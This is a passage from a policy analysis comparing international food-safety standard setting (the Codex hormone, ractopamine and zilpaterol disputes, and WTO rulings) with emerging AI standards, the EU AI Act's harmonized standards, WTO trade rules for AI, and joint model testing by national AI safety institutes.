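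The tribunals made Japan and Australia show the evidence for their import restrictions and found it insufficient, though they did not prove that either government was protecting its apple growers. Japan had set out its rule on testing each variety in an official guide but had not published the rule. It argued that it had no duty to, because the guide was not legally enforceable. The Appellate Body disagreed, since exporters had to deal with the rule whatever its legal status. The EU also had to commission research on hormones in beef to defend its ban, so Europeans knew much more about the subject after 1998 than before.

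Exposing a government's reasons does not always help a panel deal with them. Orellana points out that a government may have good and bad motives for the same measure, and that the WTO may be unable to remove the protectionist part without weakening the protection the measure provides. Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, think that tribunals' rulings on Article 5.7 have balanced governments' freedom to be cautious against their duties to be open and not to discriminate, but that the case law has not developed smoothly.

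The system has worked better for plant pests than for hormones, mainly because the disputed facts were easier to check. More fumigation trials could have shown whether an apple's variety affects how well fumigation works. But no practical study of beef eaters could detect one extra cancer in a million women, so reputable scientists could keep disagreeing indefinitely.

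## What food harmonization achieved, 1999 to 2026

After the inconclusive hormone ruling of 2008, the EU opened another WTO case, and in January 2009 the United States revised its list of European goods facing retaliatory tariffs. The two sides settled that May, before any tribunal had ruled. The EU kept its ban but offered greater market access to beef from cattle that had never received hormones.

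### A quota in place of a ruling

The EU gave this access through a tariff-rate quota, which lets a fixed amount of a product enter each year at a low or zero duty. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby, says the United States agreed in exchange not to raise duties on the listed European goods and eventually to remove the retaliatory tariffs. The EU opened the quota with a regulation of 13 July 2009, cited in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2019), and later enlarged the quota to 45,000 tonnes a year.

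Neither side had to concede anything about oestradiol. American ranchers could sell to Europe on much the same terms as under the 1989 hormone-free programme.

The settlement had a flaw for the United States, because WTO rules also required the EU to open the quota to other countries' exporters, as a European Parliament summary explains. By 2019 the United States was sending only about 13,000 tonnes a year duty-free, or 29 percent of the quota, and the American trade office, USTR, thought that amount might decline. Three American meat industry groups had asked for tariff action against the EU in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) found that the two sides still disagreed about the law and the science.

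The second settlement, signed in August 2019, gave the United States its own share of the quota. That share began at 18,500 tonnes a year, worth about $220 million, according to FreightWaves' *Deal to allow more US beef exports to EU*, and was to reach 35,000 tonnes over seven years. USTR valued the full share at about $420 million a year, 3.6 times the value of the European trade that the United States could put tariffs on under the 1999 authorization.

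The EU kept the total quota unchanged, and its diplomatic service, the EEAS, stressed that other exporters could use whatever the American share left over. Those exporters could compete for 32,000 tonnes when the Americans were sending 13,000, but they will have only 10,000 once the American share reaches its full size. Beef producers in other countries therefore bore much of the cost of ending the transatlantic dispute.

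European consumers will hardly notice the change, since 35,000 tonnes spread over about 450 million people is less than 80 grams each per year. It was a real gain for American ranchers willing to give up implants. But the EU could offer such a deal only because exporters wanted to enter its rich market. A small country with an equally sincere ban would have had less to offer.

### Hormone beef in the trade talks of 2025 and 2026

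President Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed to a much wider tariff deal in July 2025. The United States would charge 15 percent on most European exports, while the EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) lists the American farm products that would get better access, including pork and bison but not beef. The German Marshall Fund (2025) noted that chicken is also missing. Chicken is another old dispute, because American processors wash carcasses with chlorine, which the EU forbids.

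The Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line" and said it would not negotiate on them, according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025). In the joint statement, both sides promised to work on non-tariff barriers to trade in food, but their only examples were the sanitary certificates for pork and dairy products. Copa-Cogeca, which represents European farmers, still worried that this work might lead to concessions on standards.

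In May 2026 USTR welcomed the EU's progress on the tariff legislation but said that Brussels still needed to address non-tariff barriers, Reuters reported in *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). EU governments gave the deal their final approval on 25 June, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The EU had accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States without offering to change the hormone ban.

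### The votes on ractopamine and zilpaterol

Codex had meanwhile taken up two newer growth promoters, ractopamine and zilpaterol. Both are beta-agonists, drugs that farmers add to feed so that animals grow more muscle. The EU has banned growth promoters of this kind, and meat from animals treated with them, since 1996.

Codex voted on the ractopamine limits in July 2012. They allowed 10 µg per kilogram in the muscle of pigs and cattle, 40 µg in liver and 90 µg in kidney, according to the FAO (2012). According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), Codex had held the limits at the last step of its procedure since 2010, and the debate in Rome changed nobody's position. Ghana asked for a vote. The EU then asked for a secret ballot, although in 1995 the European Commission's observer had complained about secrecy when the United States requested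 one. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41 and voted 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision. They adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

USDA, the American agriculture department, wrote that JECFA had settled the scientific issues, apart from a limit for lung tissue, and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. This was not quite fair, because the EU also had a scientific objection. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites the EU's food safety authority, which had found too little data to propose any limit and could not rule out a risk to health. Still, the EU would probably have kept its general ban on growth promoters even if its scientists had been satisfied.

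The European market stayed closed to meat containing ractopamine after the Codex vote. A Commission spokesman said the EU would keep its ban, and China, Russia and India also opposed the drug, according to eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012). Taiwan was already planning to ease its ban on American beef containing ractopamine. Its government said it would use the Codex result only as a reference, according to eFeedLink's *Codex decision will not stir Taiwan's US beef policy* (2012). Russia became stricter and blocked most American meat over ractopamine in early 2013.

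Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that exporters had wanted the limits partly because a Codex standard makes it easier to challenge another country's ban. EU ministers understood this too. In conclusions adopted that October, the Council of the EU (2012) regretted that a majority of only two votes had set an international standard. But no WTO ruling on ractopamine followed, and some of the pressure fell on producers instead. In February 2020, Tyson Foods, one of the largest American meat companies, stopped buying pigs raised on ractopamine, largely so that it could sell more pork to China, even though the Codex limits permitted residues of the drug.

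The EU had also tried to stop the zilpaterol standard before JECFA evaluated the drug. At the 2012 session it opposed putting zilpaterol on JECFA's list for evaluation, arguing that it would block agreement later and that the work would be wasted. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before its risk assessment. Codex listed the drug after an FAO lawyer advised that Codex had always listed drugs that met its criteria. This was the right decision, because governments that can block an assessment don't have to explain why they disagree with its findings.

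In November 2022, members voted to advance the zilpaterol limits to Step 5 but refused to change the rules so that the limits could go straight to the final step (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022). The chairman, Steve Wearne, then consulted nearly 90 members to seek a compromise. By the next session, in November 2023, almost everyone accepted JECFA's assessment (Leprêtre, 2024). Thailand had a reservation because JECFA had considered only cattle muscle, liver and kidney, and people in some countries eat many other parts of the animal.

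At the last minute, the UK, with China's support, proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. Opponents feared that this would create "second class standards". Others said the footnote was unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary, which is true, but the reason for the proposal was the legal weight a standard carries at the WTO.

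Some developing countries that did not permit zilpaterol at home still wanted the limits, since their inspectors otherwise had nothing to test imported meat against. This was a better argument for the standard than the exporters' argument, because these countries wanted to protect their own consumers.

The footnote failed, and members voted 86 to 51 to move the limits to the final step and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time. The margin was much wider than in 1995 or 2012. In NASDA's *Letter supporting the mission of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, American state agriculture officials credited years of coalition-building. But the minority included some of the world's biggest food importers. The EU said it would not accept the meat, and the UK noted that its own law prohibited zilpaterol, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits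 and growth promoter* (2023). China called the vote a failure of Codex that undermined the principle of consensus. In 2012, after winning a vote, the United States had said that votes should be a rare exception.

The outcome for bovine somatotropin, a hormone used to increase milk production in cows, was even less conclusive. Members postponed adopting limits for it in 1995, and the limits were still at the final step before adoption in 2012, when the commission asked JECFA to review the science again.

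### The standards nobody voted on

Growth promoters account for very little of Codex's output. At the session where members split over ractopamine, Codex also adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides, over 150 provisions on food additives, and a limit for melamine in liquid infant formula. In 2022, when Codex again had to vote on a growth promoter, this time zilpaterol, it set 476 pesticide limits, according to Food Compliance International's *New food safety standards* (2022). At its 2023 session, Codex sent none of the proposals for final adoption back to a committee.

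Counting provisions exaggerates the achievement, since one pesticide can have dozens of limits for different crops. Members may also still object to a standard adopted without a vote. The revised standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older infants, took more than ten years, and the EU and the United States recorded reservations. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023) reported that the EU, Russia and three other members disagreed with a limit for cadmium in cocoa powder in 2022, but Codex adopted it anyway.

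The hygiene codes have probably had more influence than any residue limit. They set out a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A dairy using it identifies a hazard, such as bacteria in raw milk, and the step that controls it, pasteurization. The dairy sets a limit for that step, commonly 72°C for 15 seconds, monitors every batch, and decides in advance what to do with milk that fails. EU law requires most food businesses to use procedures based on HACCP, and American law requires HACCP for meat, seafood and juice. In 2022 Codex added a decision tree to help businesses identify which steps are critical.

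Codex also agreed on how to assess genetically modified (GM) foods. Under guidelines it adopted in July 2003, assessors compare a GM plant with its conventional counterpart, look for intended and unintended differences, and examine whether any new protein could be toxic or cause allergies. Two months earlier, the United States had begun a WTO case against the EU over its delays in approving GM crops. The two sides could agree on how to assess GM foods while still disputing how regulators acted on the assessments. Labelling was harder to agree on because it concerned what consumers should be told about foods that had passed the assessment. After about two decades of argument, Codex settled in 2011 for a text that mostly collected its existing labelling provisions.

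Limits depend on methods of analysis. Two laboratories may find different amounts of a drug in the same steak if they prepare or measure the sample differently, so Codex recommends particular methods and sampling plans. Sometimes it has to set limits without new measurements. In 2023, for the first time, it extended existing limits for several veterinary drugs to related species, such as from the ruminants already studied to all ruminants. This avoids the cost of studying animals that few companies would pay to test, but it assumes that the drugs behave similarly in each species.

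One reason for the difference is that almost nobody wants bacteria, mould toxins or lead in food, whereas farmers use growth promoters to make money. A country that considers the benefit worthless will not accept even a very small risk. Another reason is that hygiene codes and assessment guidelines describe procedures and leave governments free to decide which products to allow.

### Do common limits increase trade?

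Codex standards matter only if governments use them, and nobody keeps a complete record of whether they do. Codex abolished its acceptance procedure in 2005, so researchers have to compare each country's laws with the Codex texts. The timing of adoption also varies. Leprêtre notes that some countries refer directly to the Codex standard for food additives in their legislation, so changes take effect there once Codex publishes them. Other countries have to amend their own laws, which can take years.

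Economists have studied the effects on trade more closely than adoption itself. The best-known estimate concerns aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by moulds on nuts and grain that can cause liver cancer. In *Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh examined trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of two economies and the distance between them, and added the strictness of each importer's aflatoxin limit. They estimated that a stricter limit planned by the EU would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64 percent, or $670 million, compared with trade under the international standard. The stricter limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or roughly one death every two years in an EU of 371 million people.

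This was a forecast, based on differences between national rules before the new limit applied. In *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?* (2012), Xiong and Beghin examined what happened to African groundnut exports after the EU harmonized and tightened its limits in 2002. They found no significant effect on trade and concluded that supply problems at home held the exporters back more.

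The second result deserves more weight for groundnuts because it uses trade from after the change, but it does not show that the first estimate was wrong for cereals or dried fruit. In both studies, the effect of a limit is hard to isolate because rich countries tend to have strict food rules and also differ from poor ones in many other ways that affect trade. Both studies also measure what happens when an importer sets a stricter limit than the international standard, which is only indirect evidence about countries that adopt the standard. Common limits probably help exporters who can already meet them. The claim that harmonization alone would greatly increase poor countries' exports looks much weaker.

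### Who attends and who pays

Codex has become more representative since the hormone vote. In 1995, 69 countries voted or abstained on the beef hormone limits, compared with 143 in the later vote on ractopamine and 148 in the vote on zilpaterol. The 2023 session was attended by 158 countries, with some delegates joining by video.

Countries that attend do not all have the same influence. According to USDA, 580 people came to the 2012 session from 144 member countries and 36 international organizations, or about three per delegation. The United States listed 24 delegates, including eight advisers from outside government. A delegation of two or three cannot easily read hundreds of pesticide limits, follow the informal negotiations and also lobby other countries. Most of the detailed work also takes place earlier, in specialist committees that meet throughout the year.

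The FAO and the WHO pay for the Codex secretariat, and governments that host committees pay for the meetings. Members pay for their own delegates, with some help for poorer countries from a trust fund. Funding for scientific advice is the weakest part of this arrangement. In 2012 the United States and the EU, which disagreed over ractopamine, wrote a joint paper warning that the expert committees needed more funding, and they raised the possibility of taking it from non-government sources. Codex members recognized that any such money would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules protecting the experts' independence. Concern about independence was reasonable because JECFA, one of the expert committees, already relied heavily on drug companies' own studies.

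The American withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026, made the funding problem worse but did not remove the United States from Codex. Countries can belong to Codex through either parent organization, and the United States remained in the FAO. In February 2026 the U.S. Codex Office invited the public to a meeting to prepare for the next session of the veterinary drugs committee, with an FDA official as the American delegate, and was making similar preparations for the committee on methods of analysis. But the WHO helps pay for JECFA, and it had lost its largest government contributor. Any damage to Codex is therefore more likely to come from slower or less thorough scientific assessments than from American absence.

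### Food disputes without an Appellate Body

The legal side of the system has deteriorated more. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, complaining that the body had exceeded its authority and treated its own past rulings as binding. The body needs three members to hear a case, and since 11 December 2019 it has had too few to take new appeals.

WTO panels still rule on disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. The losing side can therefore block the result by itself, which the negotiators of the 1990s had tried to prevent.

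The EU and other WTO members responded in 2020 with an interim arrangement for appeals, known as the MPIA. Its members agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, using an existing provision of the WTO's dispute rules. They include Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil and China, as well as Japan and the UK, which joined later, but not the United States.

If Canada brought a new case against the EU's hormone ban today, it could therefore expect a final ruling. The United States could win the same case before a panel, but the EU could prevent a final ruling by appealing. The EU would face the same problem if it challenged an American food rule. Panels can still settle a dispute when both governments want them to. In 2022, Costa Rica lost a case over its restrictions on Mexican avocados and accepted the panel's report without appealing.

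The United States has meanwhile also used trade agreements to get its food rules accepted. Cambodia, in an agreement signed in October 2025, and Bangladesh, in one signed in February 2026, promised to recognize American food safety measures and accept certificates from American regulators, according to USTR. Indonesia agreed to recognize American oversight of meat, poultry and dairy plants. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026) lists nine partners that had signed agreements of this type, while the EU had only a framework.

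These promises resemble equivalence but lack the proof that the SPS Agreement requires from the exporter. The importers accepted American rules as part of a tariff negotiation, which does not test whether those rules are good enough. They may well be, and a poor country can save money by relying on a competent foreign regulator. But Bangladesh was in a much weaker position than the EU to refuse.

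## AI standards bodies and the trade rules that apply to AI, 2017 to 2026

AI has no equivalent of Codex in trade law. Several organizations write AI standards, and how much a standard counts in a trade dispute depends on who wrote it and on whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service.

### Who writes AI standards

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reported that SC 42 had published 31 standards and was preparing 36 more. A year later, the figures were 37 and 47. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, competes with SC 42 and had published more than 100 AI standards by 2024.

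Governments vote at Codex, but national standards bodies vote at SC 42, where many of the drafters work for companies. SC 42 also has no separate scientific committee like JECFA to assess how dangerous an AI capability is before drafting begins, so the drafters rely on whatever evidence they bring with them.

In Europe, AI standards are developed by JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC. It adopts some international standards and writes its own to fit the EU's AI Act. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The committee has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but its risk management standard is still a draft.

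Some national bodies write their own guidance. In January 2023 NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it has no power to make anyone use. The framework sorts an organization's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organization runs itself. A company seeking to comply first decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible for it. The company then assesses its AI risks, chooses controls, and explains why it left out any of those listed in the standard's annex. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, keep records, audit itself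 and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate.

The standard doesn't set how safe an AI system has to be. Suppose two companies sell software that looks for tumours in X-rays. One accepts missing one tumour in 100, and the other accepts missing one in 20. Both could hold the certificate if they wrote down and justified their criteria and followed them.

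Food hygiene codes are similar in that a dairy following HACCP also writes its own plan. But its milk may also have to meet residue limits set by someone else, which an inspector can check by testing a bottle. No comparable limits accompany ISO/IEC 42001.

One reason is that the standard is meant for any organization that provides or uses AI, from a bank to a toymaker, and no single number would suit them all. ISO and IEC also left exact metrics and thresholds out of their guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems because these vary from system to system, according to the AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of AI standards. The other reason is that setting a limit on risk is a political choice, and SC 42 has no authority to make it for governments.

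A national authority can set numerical limits for AI. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set pass marks for chatbots that companies offer to the Chinese public. Testers sample the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer. Unacceptable answers include political content that the Chinese government forbids, and few other countries would want to adopt that part of the standard.

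### The proposed testing standard

SC 42 is working on a document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that comes closer to the evaluations governments use. It would cover how to assess generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text. The project began on 12 September 2025 in a joint working group with SC 7, another ISO/IEC committee, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. By June 2026, ISO listed it as an approved work item, and a working group had prepared a draft that national bodies still have to comment and vote on.

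The planned document contains requirements as well as guidance. It treats safety as part of quality, and its methods include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also covers how to analyse and document results, which may be the most useful part for trade. If every laboratory had to report its computing budget, tools and number of attempts in the same way, two governments with different scores for the same model could at least see why.

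ISO/IEC 42119-8 will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full international standard. Its scope may also be too narrow. It has covered only text inputs and outputs since the original proposal, which appears in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, so it probably would not apply to a test like the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 attempted.

SC 42's work on benchmarks is less advanced. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2026) gives an overview of how to benchmark the quality of AI systems, but ISO's technical reports contain no requirements.

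### How the AI Act gives standards legal force

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These requirements are general, so the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that are meant to fill in the details. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonized standard.

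A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies lists these requirements as Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which deal with matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. The presumption protects a company against its regulator, unlike the one for Codex standards, which protects a government against its trading partners.

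General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonized standards yet. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Companies can instead show that they comply by using a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, but only a harmonized standard would give them the presumption of conformity.

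The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to evaluate their models, define tiers of risk and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The companies draft their own limits on acceptable risk, and the EU's AI Office can challenge their reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

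### The delays

The Commission first asked for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in mid-2025. The Council of the EU's timeline gives the second deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's research service gives it as August 2025. The standards bodies had not finished most of the work by either date.

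CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the development of standards. Their decision, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary, lets a draft skip the final vote if the earlier consultation of national members and stakeholders goes well. The committee then deals with their comments in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore gain legal force before anyone had answered a member's objection. Codex members refused a comparable shortcut for zilpaterol in 2022.

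The first harmonized standard is EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonized standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organization more than the model. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organization's own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The reason is sensible, but a company that sells worldwide has two management standards to follow.

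By October the EU had already postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. In its preamble, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed late standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a heavier burden on companies than they had expected. The main dates are now:

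- **2 August 2025:** duties began for providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act's other rules began to apply, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 December 2027:** rules begin for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** rules begin for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, a year later than planned.

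Europe's process for writing these standards has also drawn a complaint. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman records that the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. The questions are fair because the committee's drafts largely determine what the law will require in practice.

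### Goods, services and the treaty that applies

AI rules generally fall outside the SPS Agreement, because it covers only food safety and animal and plant health. Most come under two other WTO treaties, the TBT Agreement for goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) for services.

A talking doll with an AI model inside is a product, so a safety rule for it comes under the TBT Agreement. But a Brazilian company that pays to send prompts to a model on an American server is buying a service, which comes under the GATS. A model that anyone can download is harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether things delivered electronically are goods or services. One law can fall under both treaties, as the AI Act probably does.

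Even for products, the TBT Agreement may not cover every AI rule. In disputes over asbestos and sardines, the Appellate Body held that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable group of products, set out their characteristics and be mandatory. In a later dispute over seal products, it held that a production method counts only if it has a sufficient connection with the product's characteristics. That test may exclude some duties in the AI Act, many of which concern how a developer works, such as how it handles training data. A panel read "characteristics" more broadly in a case over palm oil, where it treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel. By that reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

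In 1987, the EU cited a similar doubt about production methods to keep technical experts from reviewing its hormone ban. This would be harder with AI because the EU itself notified the AI Act to the WTO under the TBT Agreement.

GATS gives foreign companies less protection, because a government's duty to let them in depends largely on what it has promised for each service. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* found that only 20 percent of members had made full commitments in the services that use AI most intensively, and another 23 percent had made partial ones. That category includes most kinds of services, so the figures do not show how many countries have promised to admit foreign chatbots, but they suggest that many governments could close their markets to a foreign AI service without breaking a specific promise.

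The TBT Agreement also does not cover the specifications governments set for their own purchases, so China probably could not use it to challenge the American order that bars federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products.

### How the rules differ from those for food

| | SPS Agreement | TBT Agreement | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose standards count? | For food safety, those of Codex | Those of any body open to all WTO members that meets the tests for an international standard setter | Those of bodies open to all WTO members |
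| Must a government have a risk assessment? | Yes | No, but a tribunal considers the risks and the available evidence | No |
| When may a government depart from a standard? | When it has a scientific justification | When the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose | Whenever it likes, though a tribunal may take the standard into account |

Since the TBT Agreement names no standard setters, a tribunal has to decide whose standards count. In 2000 the treaty's committee of members adopted six principles to guide that decision, including openness, transparency and consensus. The Appellate Body applied the openness principle in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It refused to treat the organization behind one set of rules as an international standard setter because a country could join only if the existing members agreed to invite it.

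SC 42 would probably pass that test, because ISO and IEC are open to standards bodies worldwide. CEN and CENELEC would fail it because they are European organizations. A group of national AI institutes that chose its own members would probably fail too, even if its science were good.

SC 42 is formally open, but it has few participants from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. At a session on standards in November 2026, WTO members discussed how a lack of money and expertise holds developing countries back, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

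AI restrictions are easier to defend because the TBT Agreement does not require governments to assess risks. Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The treaty's examples include health, safety, national security and preventing deceptive practices. A government would still want evidence, because a tribunal would weigh the available scientific and technical information. But it would not automatically lose without a formal risk assessment, as the EU did over hormones. The treaty also has no equivalent of the SPS Agreement's Article 5.7, so a government acting on limited evidence has no specific duty to look for more. It must, however, drop a regulation if the circumstances behind it no longer exist, or if a less restrictive rule would now be enough.

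Departing from a standard is also easier. In the sardine dispute, the Appellate Body ruled that the exporting country has to prove that the international standard would have served the importer's purpose. Peru did so because the Codex standard for sardines dealt directly with which fish could carry the name.

An AI exporter would have trouble doing the same. Suppose a country bars every model that completes the simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. The rule would not depart from ISO/IEC 42001, which contains nothing about hacking ability. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would not change this unless it included a limit as well as a method. The exporter would have to argue that the rule is stricter than necessary without an international limit to compare it with, whereas the United States could at least point to the Codex limits for hormones.

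A government that bases an AI regulation on an international standard gets weaker legal protection than it would for a food regulation. If the regulation serves one of the objectives listed in the TBT Agreement, the treaty presumes only that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The exporting country can try to rebut that presumption.

### AI measures before the WTO

The TBT Agreement has had more practical effect by making governments share draft regulations with each other. A government must notify the WTO of a draft that may significantly harm other members' trade if no international standard exists or the draft departs from one. Other members can then comment on the draft and raise a "specific trade concern" at the treaty's committee.

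The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. The following March, China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to drop a provision giving regulators access to source code. The EU replied that it had drawn on the OECD's definition, and that regulators would need to give reasons before seeing a high-risk system's code. China raised further concerns in late 2022 and in 2023, when it questioned the Act's conformity assessments and the size of its penalties. The EU answered that the penalties were modeled on those in its data protection law.

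A keyword search of the WTO's database in June 2025 found more than 500 notified measures on digital products, from drones to medical software, and about 50 trade concerns about them. According to eTrade for all, the WTO has reported 80 trade concerns focusing on AI. That figure is higher even though AI sounds like a narrower subject than digital products, so the two counts must use different definitions. The *World Trade Report* found that few TBT notifications address AI explicitly, so most of the concerns have probably been about related matters such as cybersecurity. Governments notify even less about services.

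The committee is better at airing objections than resolving them. Its minutes show little close examination of the merits, and governments often settle matters privately. Still, discussion is cheaper than litigation, and by November 2024 WTO members had raised 846 concerns under the TBT Agreement, compared with 11 disputes. In November 2026 the committee discussed another 79 concerns on all subjects. But AI fits this procedure poorly because a product may change between the time a rule is drafted and the time it applies. eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns* reports that the changing properties of digital products were identified as a particular challenge at an earlier session.

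### American objections to European rules

The United States has complained about European AI rules mostly outside the WTO. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and criticized the EU's digital laws. That April the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

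The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In the joint trade statement of the same month, the two sides had promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

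Washington is right that the burden falls unevenly, since most of the models above the AI Act's threshold for training computation have come from American companies. Under the TBT Agreement, though, an uneven effect is not discrimination if it comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States lost a case under this test in 2012 over its ban on clove cigarettes. Most of the clove cigarettes sold in the United States came from Indonesia, while the ban exempted menthol cigarettes, which American companies made. The Appellate Body found that the distinction did not justify the harm to imports, because menthol also makes smoking more attractive to young people.

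The EU has a better defense than the United States had, because the threshold does not exempt European developers and Mistral has to obey the same rules. An American case would be stronger if the Commission enforced the Act more leniently against Mistral than against OpenAI. The United States would also have trouble getting a final ruling while the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals.

The 2026 postponement of the AI Act gave American companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. It did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which the United States had lobbied against in its April 2025 letter.

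## Building a common method for evaluating AI models, 2024 to 2026

Food laboratories can get comparable results by using the methods of analysis that Codex recommends. Governments that test AI models need something similar, but the ISO standard that might help them is still a draft. Their testing institutes have been working on a common method since 2024. The institutes now agree on much of how to run a test, but not on how a score should count as evidence of risk.

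### The Network and its first joint test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as host and first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, where companies developed DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, is not a member. Neither is India, although *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts it among 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar.

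According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the network's members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. A government can accept all six criteria without committing to a particular test or limit, which probably made agreement easier.

Just before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but it scored 89.9 percent on GSM8K in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the American institute's. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the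 teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, which reduced the largest difference between institutes from 6.5 points to 1.6.

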